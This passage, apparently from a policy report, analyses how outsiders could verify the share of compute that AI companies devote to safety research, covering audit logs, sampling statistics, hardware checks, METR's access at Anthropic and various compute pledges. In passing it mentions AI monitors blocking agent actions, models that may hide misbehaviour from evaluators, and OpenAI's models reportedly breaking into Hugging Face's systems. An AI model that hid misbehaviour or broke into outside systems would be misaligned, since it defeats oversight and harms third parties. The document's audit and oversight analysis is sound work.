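Anthropic also monitors its agents, but IT之家 gives counts of events, not compute. One system checks actions before agents carry them out. Of more than a billion decisions in August 2026, it blocked about one in 47,000. Another system reviews finished work, marks about 100,000 conversations a week for a closer look, and sends around 50 of those to people. If we knew how many GPU-hours this takes, and OpenAI's value of c, we could at least compare the two companies' monitoring.

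Readers could compare a percentage from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI with Anthropic's only if they knew what total it was a share of, what period it covered, and how the company had counted classifiers, monitoring and mixed work.

### Compute as one metric among several

The metrics that Chan and colleagues want companies to track as AI takes over more AI research include the distribution of compute and the capital share of research spending. In economics, capital share usually means the part spent on equipment, such as chips, instead of people. Chan and colleagues consider both metrics fairly straightforward for a company to track. They also suggest that outside researchers estimate the distribution of compute from public sources.

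For governments, they recommend confidential reporting, possibly with only industry-wide totals. This would protect commercial secrets, but a total can hide a company that gives little to safety. If three companies with equal compute gave 2, 4 and 12 percent of it to safety research, the industry figure would be 6 percent. A regulator with the separate figures could question the company at 2 percent, but the public, seeing only the industry figure, could not.

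Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research, for example by surveying staff and testing how well AI does each kind of work. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. A higher score on a coding test is easy to see, but a model that seems to behave better may only have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

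If they are right, a constant safety share would produce less and less safety progress relative to capabilities progress. Suppose that a company gives safety research 6 percent of its research compute and capabilities research the rest, that results grow in proportion to compute, and that AI triples the results per GPU-hour in capabilities research but only doubles them in safety research. To keep the same balance of results, the company would have to raise safety's share to about 8.7 percent.

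Automation can also raise safety's share of compute without any increase in safety work. An engineer writing a test for deceptive behaviour uses very little compute, while an AI agent writing the same test uses GPU-hours. If safety teams hand over their work to agents faster than other teams do, as IT之家's reading of the 12 percent would suggest, their share of compute will grow even if they write only as many tests as before. Companies could distinguish this effect from an increase in safety work by reporting the compute that agents use for safety work separately from the compute for safety experiments, and by publishing the number of researchers alongside both.

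## How outsiders could check the figures

A safety share is safety compute divided by total compute, and a company can get either number wrong. It may count capabilities research as safety research, or it may leave some of its chips out of the total. Lifland divides an auditor's work the same way, into confirming that the recorded compute was used as the company reports and confirming that the company has no unrecorded compute.

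An auditor can check a company's chip count against invoices, electricity meters and information from suppliers, which the company can't alter as easily as its own records. But someone has to read the company's code, data and project descriptions to judge what a job was for.

### Logs, totals and a published breakdown

Dean and Larsen propose a four-step procedure. The company logs every job, sorts the jobs and adds up their GPU-hours, and publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor then verifies it.

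Each entry in the log gives the job's GPU-hours, the type of chip and the time, plus details that depend on the kind of work. A research entry names the job's owner and points to its code and datasets. A customer entry gives the account, the model, the amount of text it processed and whether the conversation was later used for training. A monitoring entry points to the monitored work.

Research entries also link each job to the AI agent that started it and to any jobs and agents that the job itself started. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to test a safety idea, and the agent launches forty training runs overnight. An auditor can use the links to trace all forty runs to one project and ask the engineer about it. Without the links, the auditor might not find anyone who remembers what the runs were for.

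If an AI company has agreed not to keep a customer's conversations, the log records how much text the model processed but not what the text was about. This hardly affects checks on a pledge to spend a share of compute on safety, because little safety research takes place in customers' conversations. It matters more for checks on a limit on capabilities research, because the auditor has to know that work recorded as customer use really came from customers.

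The company converts the hours to a common unit, sorts the jobs and estimates idle time. It then publishes its percentages, along with its method, its conversion ratios, the likely error and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. The discrepancies may be the most useful part for a sceptical reader, because an auditor who finds none among millions of jobs probably didn't check thoroughly.

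Dean and Larsen expect that regular disclosure would also make companies check themselves, because a chief executive and board would want to be sure the report wasn't false. That works only if they would face consequences for a false report. Dean and Larsen warn that staff could mislead their own leaders, so an auditor needs to talk to the engineers who run the jobs as well as the executives who sign the report.

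### Matching the log against chips, bills and power

An auditor can start with the number of chips. Suppose a company has 100,000 identical GPUs and reports on a two-week period (336 hours). The chips can supply at most 33.6 million GPU-hours, and the log should list each one as part of a job or as idle time.

| Record | GPU-hours (millions) |
|---|---|
| Chips multiplied by hours | 33.60 |
| Jobs in the log | 29.90 |
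| Idle time in the log | 2.35 |
| Unexplained | 1.35 |

The unexplained hours make up 4 percent of the total. They may have an innocent cause, such as a logging failure or a batch of chips that arrived halfway through the period. If the company can't explain them, they should be included in the published list of discrepancies.

A gap of this size hardly changes the share of compute that goes to safety research. If safety research used 1.34 million GPU-hours, that is 4.0 percent of the total, or 4.2 percent if the company leaves out the unexplained hours. The gap matters more for a cap on capabilities research, which might have used 64 or 68 percent of the compute. An auditor checking a safety pledge can therefore accept a somewhat incomplete count of the hardware, and should put more effort into checking how the compute is labeled.

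Auditors also need to check the number of chips. Cloud partners own virtually all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so an auditor can compare the AI company's log with the cloud company's invoices. If the cloud company billed for 33.6 million GPU-hours and the log accounts for 25 million, someone has to explain the difference. Google DeepMind largely uses its parent company's chips, for which there are no outside invoices. An auditor would need purchase and delivery records, or would have to count the machines.

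A site's electricity use provides a rougher check. Busy GPUs draw much more power than idle ones, so something is wrong if a site reports a quarter of its chips idle but draws as much power as it would at full load. Differences of a few percent are too small to verify this way, because cooling needs change with the weather and some jobs use more power per chip than others.

### Testing the labels with a sample

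An auditor can't read every job in a large company's log but can estimate how many labels are wrong from a random sample. Suppose a company reports that safety research took 6 percent of its research compute. The auditor draws 100 jobs from those labeled as safety, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its GPU-hours. After reading the code, data and project descriptions, the auditor concludes that 30 of the jobs were not safety research under the company's published definition.

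Because larger jobs had a greater chance of selection, the result applies to GPU-hours and not to the number of jobs. About 70 percent of the hours with a safety label went to safety research:

corrected share = 6% × 0.70 = 4.2%

A different sample of 100 jobs would have given a slightly different answer. The standard error of this estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 0.046. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so between 61 and 79 percent of the hours had the right label. The safety share is therefore probably between 3.7 and 4.7 percent, well below the reported 6 percent. Checking 400 jobs would take four times the work and halve the uncertainty, narrowing the interval to between 3.9 and 4.5 percent if the error rate stayed the same.

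Sampling jobs without regard to size could give a badly misleading result. If a safety team ran 990 small experiments and ten large ones that used 90 percent of its GPU hours, a random sample of 100 jobs would include, on average, only one of the large ones.

The calculation assumes the 30 mislabelled jobs were other research. If they had been serving customers, their hours would also drop out of the research total, and the safety share would be 4.3 percent instead of 4.2.

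The interval reflects only sampling error, not disagreement about what counts as safety research. If a strict reviewer rejects 35 of the 100 jobs and a lenient one rejects 25, their estimates are 3.9 and 4.5 percent, even before accounting for sampling error. Two people should therefore label the same jobs separately, and the auditor should publish how often they disagreed.

This sample can only lower the company's figure, because it contains only jobs that the company called safety research. To find safety work under other labels, the auditor needs a separate sample from the remaining 94 percent of research compute, and it has to be much larger because such work is rare there. If one of 100 sampled jobs turns out to be safety research, the best estimate of the total share rises from 4.2 to 5.1 percent. But the true rate among these jobs could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about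 5 percent, so the missing safety work might be negligible or might exceed the 4.2 points correctly labelled. Even if the auditor found none in 100 jobs, nearly 3 percentage points could be missing. To reduce that margin to half a point, the auditor would have to check about 560 jobs and find none.

The auditor can save time by letting the company nominate safety jobs that it thinks it failed to count. A company with a minimum to meet has a strong incentive to search for these jobs, and the auditor can check them as strictly as any others. The auditor can then make better use of its time by checking the jobs that already count towards the pledge.

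### What an error of 6 percent would mean

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown of AI development, because companies under a binding limit would have strong reasons to misreport. They estimate that extra auditing measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even then, assuming companies accept the measures and give the auditor enough access to carry them out. They based this estimate on reasoning rather than a trial audit, and they write that they are not very confident in any given detail of their proposal.

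Errors can come from mislabelled jobs, chips missing from the inventory, wrong conversion ratios, and computing that another organisation does for the company. Apart from mislabelling, Dean and Larsen worry most about outside computing. They recommend that companies state in each report that they have not hidden work by mislabelling it or having it done elsewhere. A specific statement gives the auditor something to test and makes it harder for the company to claim a misunderstanding later.

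How much a 6 percent error matters depends on what it is a percentage of. Dean and Larsen's example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and 4 percent for other research. If the error is 6 percentage points of total compute, capabilities research took between 58 and 70 percent, which is precise enough to show that the company is far above a 20 percent cap. But other research took between 0 and 10 percent, a range too wide for checking a safety pledge. If the error is instead 6 percent of each category, other research took between 3.8 and 4.2 percent. A company with a safety pledge should therefore publish an error estimate for safety research alone.

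### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders can estimate how much compute a company has without its cooperation. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. The estimates combine research, training and inference, so outsiders can use them as the total when calculating the share used for safety, but can't tell from them how much compute goes to safety.

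Estimates like these can be far off. In August 2026 a *Guardian* investigation found, based on internal documents, that Microsoft had 2.2 million AI chips in operation. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026) reports that this was half as many as experts had forecast. If an outsider correctly learned that 40,000 of a company's chips were doing safety research but overestimated its total by the same factor of two, they would calculate a share of 4 percent when the true share was 8 percent.

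Cloud companies have better data on GPU use. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and colleagues, argues that these companies can work out how much compute a customer's job used, and whether it was large-scale training or inference, mostly from information they already hold. A training run may keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data, while the inference load from chatbot users rises and falls with the time of day. The cloud company can see this difference without reading the customer's data, but it can't tell what the customer was training the model for.

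Sastry and colleagues also proposed reports from cloud companies, along with an international register of AI chips and ways to monitor jobs without revealing private data. A register would show who owns which chips, which would help an auditor confirm the inventory, especially at companies that own their hardware. It would not show how anyone used the chips.

Nvidia has built a tool called Fleet Intelligence that tracks where its chips are, to help combat smuggling. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that a chip has left the country. For a compute pledge, location checks could at most confirm that a company's chips are roughly where they are listed in its inventory.

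Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes using the chips themselves to check training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and the developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors could then test whether the recorded training would have produced those snapshots. Shavit also proposed monitoring chip sales so that inspectors would know which chips to examine. The scheme is meant to catch large training runs that break an agreed rule. It would miss many safety experiments because they are too small, and others because they only run a finished model.

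A newer approach measures the electric current that a GPU draws. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares this current with reference recordings of the work the GPU's owner declares, which can separate training from inference and from idle time. The paper tests the check with complete, incomplete and corrupt recordings, and looks at how stable the results are over time and how often the monitor raises an alarm. An alarm would mean that the current doesn't fit the declaration, and someone would still have to find out why.

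| Evidence | Quantity of compute | Type of work | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates of capacity | Roughly | No | No |
| Cloud companies' records | Yes | Often | No |
| Chip registers and location checks | Number of chips, not their use | No | No |
| Snapshots and training records | For training runs | Yes | Not by themselves |
| Electric current | Whether chips are busy | Yes | No |
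| Company logs, code and staff interviews | Yes | Yes | Yes, with judgement |

The early proposals were not designed to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, and better sensors won't solve that problem. A GPU does much the same arithmetic when a team trains a model to hide a flaw, in order to test a detector, as when it trains a model to write better code. An expert with a detailed training record might work out the purpose by reading the code and data, but that is the same job an auditor would do with the company's logs.

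Outside evidence can still reveal contradictions. If a company lists a block of chips as running safety tests on finished models, but the chips' electrical current shows that they were used for training for three weeks, the auditor knows which jobs to ask about.

These tools are mostly not ready. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), an overview by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause AI training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. That conclusion is about rival countries that may cheat and won't share their records. An auditor invited by a company can ask for its invoices, so checking a compute pledge doesn't have to wait for new hardware.

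### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists compute allocation among the private information that auditors should receive, along with training details, governance records and staff interviews. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much an auditor took on trust.

| Level | Basis of the audit | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
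| 1 | Mostly information from the company, usually about particular systems | Best existing practice, recommended as a baseline |
| 2 | More private information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the most advanced companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions, and a fuller check of systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

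The checks on labels, chips and invoices would probably count as level 2. The auditor sees the actual logs and compares them with other companies' records, but still assumes that nobody has produced a convincing set of fake records. Such an auditor can report that the records support a share of 4.2 percent, but can't rule out that the company faked them.

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them stop holding. For a compute share, that could happen within weeks if the company opens a new data centre or merges its safety team into another group. They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and rules that stop companies from choosing auditors for their leniency. Both would matter for a safety pledge, because the auditor has to make many judgements about borderline jobs. In the sampling example, a company would gain more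 than half a percentage point by replacing a strict reviewer with a lenient one.

### METR's work at Anthropic

In late 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's compute data and published its conclusions. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on training compute, headcount, test scores and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

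METR was trying to measure how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not what share of compute went to safety. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor nearer 1.3 or 3.

Readers cannot see most of the evidence behind that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

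METR's private access let it compare Anthropic's public statements with the company's internal ones. In August, Anthropic announced that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company put its central estimate just below 2 in a private version of that report and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its own estimate, but only someone who had seen both versions could tell how close that estimate was to 2. A company could describe the share of its compute that goes to safety just as vaguely, since "below 10 percent" is true of both 9.9 percent and 1 percent.

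METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that close access had not led METR to simply repeat the company's views.

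Outside assessments don't always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot project on the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. It states that, except where the text notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing that mattered to its conclusions. But competitors may learn more from evidence about how fast a company's research is moving than from evidence about misbehaving agents. If so, an audit of compute allocation would probably be heavily redacted, like the autumn assessment.

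Outside investigators can also get much less access than METR had. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They could answer only seven questions agreed with OpenAI beforehand and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any private information from their report. Six days might be enough to review a sample of 100 jobs, but if auditors can't add questions after finding something odd in the logs, the company has largely decided in advance what they can find.

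### Evaluators who stay inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training. Amodei called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments" and compared it with banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

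Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and talking to other organisations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that METR's team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their published conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

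Evaluators who stay all year could check a compute pledge better than auditors who visit on a known date. They could sample any week and see whether safety jobs waited in the queue while other teams' jobs ran. They could also hear from researchers whose requests for GPUs had been refused. But access like an employee's may not be enough, because most employees at a large company can't open its cloud contracts or see every team's budget. The agreement with the evaluators should therefore name the logs, invoices and records of refused requests that they may read.

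Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR says its staff have social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people for the task and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has given them.

The criticism about social ties is fair, but it matters less for a compute audit if METR publishes its sampling method and results, because a second auditor could then repeat the check. The staffing problem can be solved with money and time, and a few people can review several hundred jobs. The objection about authority is much harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its government supervisor after an unwelcome finding, but Anthropic could end an audit because its commitment is voluntary. An auditor who fears losing access may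 soften a conclusion without being asked. A fixed-term contract would help, particularly if the auditor could publicly disclose that the company had ended it early.

### Private evidence and public proof

Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. This makes compute pledges harder to check, because the auditor's best evidence is what the company least wants to publish. The concern is reasonable, since a competitor could use detailed logs to work out how large the next model will be, which research ideas are getting more chips and which the company has dropped.

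Sharing the data with an evaluator also carries some risk. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. An auditor with several AI companies' compute logs would be an even more attractive target. The auditor could reduce the risk by reading the logs on each company's own machines and taking away only its results.

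In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more evidence because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and the field has no settled methods for measuring the danger of losing control of AI. If the public gets only an evaluator's verdict, other researchers can't examine the reasoning or use it to develop safety standards.

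The argument is strongest for judgements such as whether a model is dangerous. The share of compute used for safety is a simpler claim, because the total comes from counting and two reviewers can apply a written definition to the same job. But the definition also needs public testing, because readers who never see examples of borderline jobs can't tell whether the auditor's idea of safety research resembles theirs.

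Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest when an auditor can accept less access in exchange for more data. They tested simulated auditors on small AI models and language models, varying how far each auditor could see inside the model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing its analysis used. More questions and more computing helped more than seeing inside the model when the auditor was estimating how differently the model treated two groups of people. But seeing inside was decisive for detecting that a developer had substituted a false answer. Something similar probably holds for compute logs. A larger sample gives a better estimate of how many labels are wrong, but it won't show that someone has falsified the log. To detect that, the auditor needs access to the original code, the invoices and the people who ran the jobs.

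Companies could publish much of the proof without revealing their secrets, because a percentage doesn't disclose the number of chips behind it. For the company in the sampling example, the auditor could publish the following:

- The company reported that safety took 6 percent of its research compute.
- Of 100 safety-labelled jobs, 30 were mislabelled, which gives a corrected share of 3.7 to 4.7 percent.
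- Two reviewers disagreed about 10 of the jobs.
- The log left 4 percent of the available GPU-hours unexplained.
- The auditor read the cloud invoices but could not interview staff on two of the projects.

Readers could see from this list that the reported 6 percent was too high and how far to trust the correction, while competitors would learn very little. Short descriptions of some sampled jobs would reveal more, so the company could delay publishing them for a few months or describe a sensitive project in general terms. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors give the full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. If the company removes something from the summary, the auditor should at least be free to say whether the missing part would change the percentage, as METR was free to do for its own findings at Anthropic.

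## Other compute commitments in AI governance and how checkable they were

An auditor can only check a company's logs against a specific commitment. OpenAI's pledge contains few specifics, and most other promises and demands about AI safety contain even fewer. The clearest exceptions come from public supercomputing programmes, which have no special connection to AI safety. Governments have promised stated shares of machine time through these programmes for years, and they routinely deliver the time and publish who received it.

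### A demand for one third of research budgets

In October 2023, and again in the journal *Science* in May 2024, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and more than twenty co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. This is the best-known figure besides OpenAI's 20 percent. Gan mentions the call alongside OpenAI's pledge as an early commitment of compute to safety, but it was a nonbinding demand and concerned money rather than compute.

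A third of a budget can mean very different amounts of compute. Suppose a company spends $900 million a year on AI research, with $600 million going to compute and $300 million to staff and everything else. It could spend one third of that budget on safety by putting $200 million into safety staff and outside grants and $100 million into compute for safety work, which would be 17 percent of its research compute. If it instead spent $50 million on safety staff and $250 million on compute for safety work, safety would get 42 percent.

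In the same example, if safety work used 6 percent of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week of July 2026, it would account for $36 million of the $600 million. To reach a third of its budget, the company would have to spend another $264 million on safety, or 88 percent of its research spending other than compute. Anthropic may divide its budget differently, and its 6 percent leaves out safeguard classifiers and mixed work, some of which would probably count as "safety and ethical use". Still, a company that spends most of its research budget on compute would find it hard to reach one third with so small a share of that compute going to safety.

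Outsiders can't do this calculation for a real company with much confidence. Listed companies publish their total spending on research and development, but at a large technology company the total covers phones and office software as well as AI. The phrase "ethical use" also widens the category beyond safety research to include work on, for example, bias and privacy.

Bengio and his co-authors were writing an appeal rather than a contract, so this is hardly a criticism of them. People can use their number to judge companies. Later proposals for minimum shares, such as the one from the AI Futures Project that Gan cites, apply directly to compute, so at least nobody has to guess how a budget is split between chips and salaries.

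### Nvidia's $250 million for British researchers

On 14 October 2026, Nvidia promised to provide computing power worth $250 million over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to webindia123's *NVIDIA to invest USD 250 million in UK AI safety research* (2026), which relays the company's statement. Most of it is for the wider British research community. A portion goes to Imperial College London and two research labs, BOLD (led by the University of Oxford) and SOFAIR (led by University College London).

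Researchers will get access to machines but no cash. This helps safety teams that have experiments ready but lack GPUs, though not teams that can't afford engineers.

When Nvidia made the announcement, it had not chosen the technical design, the commercial conditions or the British cloud companies that will supply the machines, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). It also did not disclose how much each lab will get. A week later, Imperial still gave no details of which projects or departments would benefit, according to Carrillo's *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK* (2026). The coverage mentions no reporting schedule and no remedy if Nvidia provides less than it pledged.

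Even the yearly amount is slightly unclear. Webindia123 and Radar Digital report $50 million a year, while EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) describes this as an average. Outsiders could ask after twelve months whether Nvidia had provided a fixed yearly amount, but if the figure is only an average, Nvidia could leave most of the compute to the last year, as OpenAI's wording also allowed.

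The commercial conditions determine how much compute a dollar represents. To illustrate, at $4 an hour for an H100, $50 million buys 12.5 million GPU-hours, enough to keep about 1,400 chips busy for a year, while at $2 an hour it buys twice as much. A supplier may charge a casual customer far more than one who books thousands of chips for a year, so Nvidia could value the same machines at either end of a wide range. To check the pledge meaningfully, outsiders would need to know the number of GPU-hours, the type of chip and the price that Nvidia used.

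The amount of compute a dollar pledge buys also changes with prices. If chips kept improving at the pace Epoch AI estimates, $50 million would buy nearly three times as much compute in the fifth year as in the first, but another price rise like the one in early 2026 would cut the amount it buys by 23 percent. OpenAI's pledge of a fixed amount of 2023 compute did not expose researchers to price rises, but gave them no benefit from cheaper chips.

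This is a lot of computing for British academics, but little compared with what AI companies use. By the earlier rough estimate, Nvidia's $50 million a year would cover about three weeks of Anthropic's compute for safety research. Even at the lower of the two prices, the gift is less than 0.2 percent of the capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Its value depends largely on whether it supports work the companies would not do, or work that people outside them should do independently.

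#### What would count as safety research

Nvidia says the compute is for research to make AI agents safer and more secure, but some of the named recipients do much broader work. BOLD develops ways for AI systems to learn, adapt and work alongside people. SOFAIR explores new open-source AI architectures and ways to make AI more accessible. Work on better architectures or ways of learning counts as capabilities research under most definitions, including Dean and Larsen's. Imperial's work on safety engineering and robotics is closer to the stated purpose.

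The labs may well use Nvidia's machines only for their safety projects. Checking this would require a list of the projects, with a short description and the GPU-hours for each. Without one, a lab could move its existing safety experiments onto the donated machines and use the freed capacity for a new architecture. Every donated GPU-hour would then go to safety research, but the lab would do no more of it than before.

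Earmarked gifts can displace other funding, a known problem that is a practical concern here because the labs have also been promised public money. In June the British government announced up to £60 million for BOLD and SOFAIR over six years. Radar Digital reports that Nvidia's compute adds to this funding and does not replace it. An outsider could test that by comparing the GPU-hours the labs use for safety before and after the gift, if someone records the earlier figure now.

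The programme also includes work on repeatable tests for AI agents, partly with two Nvidia technologies, OpenShell and Sentry. If a university finds a flaw in OpenShell, the research makes agents safer and also improves an Nvidia product. Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*, reports a warning from Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, that researchers who work mainly with one vendor's tools may produce benchmarks that reflect those tools. Bandyopadhyay wants the government to insist on open publication and to tie the work to its own plans for evaluating AI.

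Open publication would also help with checking, because papers usually name the machines researchers used. A reader could then trace some of the compute to results without asking Nvidia. But failed experiments rarely become papers, so papers can't replace a yearly count.

As with OpenAI's pledge, much of the benefit to Nvidia came before any of the compute. Another analyst, Chris Beauchamp of the trading firm IG, told Koopman that the announcements help the company build goodwill with governments. Nvidia also plans to take minority stakes in five British startups. This doesn't make the gift less useful to researchers.

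### Gifts to the US National AI Research Resource

In January 2024, the US National Science Foundation started a pilot of the National AI Research Resource with other federal agencies and about two dozen companies and nonprofits. The pilot is meant to give researchers and teachers computing, data and models that they can't afford. Its first call for projects focused on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and it later opened to many other subjects.

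The companies promised different amounts and kinds of support. Nvidia offered $30 million in support, of which $24 million was computing on its cloud platform. Microsoft offered $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for using its models in research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society.

A promise of "up to" some amount is weak because it sets only a maximum. OpenAI could have kept its word by giving out $1,000 in credits. A company may have an honest reason for such wording, since it doesn't know how many suitable researchers will apply. But if the total was low, an outsider would need the number of applications and refusals to tell whether demand was weak or the company was stingy.

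Credits for using a model also differ from GPU time. A researcher with credits can send a model thousands of questions and study its answers. But training the model with a planted flaw, or examining its internal numbers, requires access to the model itself and the chips that run it. A million dollars in credits would therefore not have helped with many of the experiments the Superalignment team wanted to run.

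Delivery is easier to check for the pilot than at OpenAI. In May 2024 the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 projects, and the pilot keeps a public list of who was awarded computing time and on which resource. Outsiders can ask the professor running a listed project whether the time was delivered.

These first 35 projects ran on machines that the government already funded, so they are good evidence that the pilot delivered compute but say little about whether the companies did. The list of awards also records how much compute was allocated, not how much was used. To check Nvidia's $24 million, someone would have to add up the hours researchers used on its platform and know what price Nvidia put on each hour.

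In its Transparency Hub, a public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments, Anthropic reports a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation on health, education and economic mobility. Because the sum combines grants, credits for Claude and technical support over four years, readers can't work out from it how much computing the partnership provides, although they can see the period and the partner.

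### Public supercomputers

The US Department of Energy owns some of the world's fastest supercomputers and allocates much of their computing time through a programme called INCITE. Researchers apply once a year. Reviewers judge the science and whether the applicants' software can make good use of such a large machine, and the department publishes the winning projects.

INCITE may assign up to 60 percent of the available time on the department's leading machines at the Oak Ridge and Argonne national laboratories. The rest goes to another of the department's programmes and to the laboratories' directors, who keep some for smaller or more urgent projects. The base is easy to work out, because the machines are public and don't change much from month to month. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, has about 9,400 nodes, which are the separate computers that make up the machine, with four GPUs in each:

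9,400 nodes × 8,760 hours = 82 million node-hours a year

INCITE's 60 percent share is therefore at most about 49 million node-hours on Frontier, or nearly 200 million GPU-hours. The real figure is lower because the laboratory needs some hours for maintenance.

"Up to 60 percent" has the same weakness as OpenAI's "up to $1 million", but here it does little harm because outsiders can compare the promised share with the awards and the actual use. Each winning project's award, in node-hours, is public, so anyone can add up the awards and see how close the programme comes to its limit. The laboratories also report each year how long their machines were running, how much of that time jobs used and how many hours each programme received. The Department of Energy reviews these reports against targets.

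INCITE also has a remedy, but it applies to the researchers. If a project has used very little of its award by the spring, or less than half by September, Oak Ridge can take back part of what remains and give it to others. This addresses AI companies' worry that fixed reservations would leave hours idle. The laboratory also has to decide whether the project was too slow, so there is a record of why a year-end total was low.

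A share of the hours still doesn't guarantee every project equal access. Oak Ridge's scheduler favours very large jobs, which makes sense because Oak Ridge built the machine for them. If a company copied this rule along with INCITE's shares, small safety experiments could end up at the back of the queue.

The European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together through an organisation called EuroHPC, and the EU gets a share of each machine's time in proportion to what it paid. Its share is half on the largest machines, such as LUMI in Finland, and 35 percent on several smaller ones. The host country, or the group of countries that paid for the rest, controls the remaining time. LUMI has about 11,900 GPUs, so the EU's half is at most 52 million GPU-hours a year.

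EuroHPC then allocates its share of LUMI's computing time to researchers through open calls and publishes the projects it selects. Its claim to that time is unusually strong because the EU has already paid for it and the machine's governing rules set out the share. If the Finnish operators used all of LUMI themselves, they would be taking something the EU had bought. A safety team has no such claim to compute if its managers turn down its request.

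### General promises about AI safety

Most voluntary agreements on AI don't mention amounts of compute. The Biden administration obtained commitments from seven AI companies in July 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI announced its 20 percent pledge, and from eight more, including Nvidia, that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Akin Gump's *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies' promises, which included testing products internally and externally before release, protecting themselves against hackers and insiders, labeling AI-generated content and sharing information about risks.

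The 2023 text also commits the companies to research on the risks that AI poses to society. It specifies no share of compute, no budget and no number of researchers, so a company with one researcher on the subject could say it was keeping the promise. OpenAI signed the joint text, which understandably contains nothing like OpenAI's own compute pledge, since the other six companies would have had to accept any number it included.

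Other parts of the agreement are easier to check. For instance, outsiders can see whether a company labels the images its models make. But nobody had the job of checking. When the first companies signed, O'Brien and Miller pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

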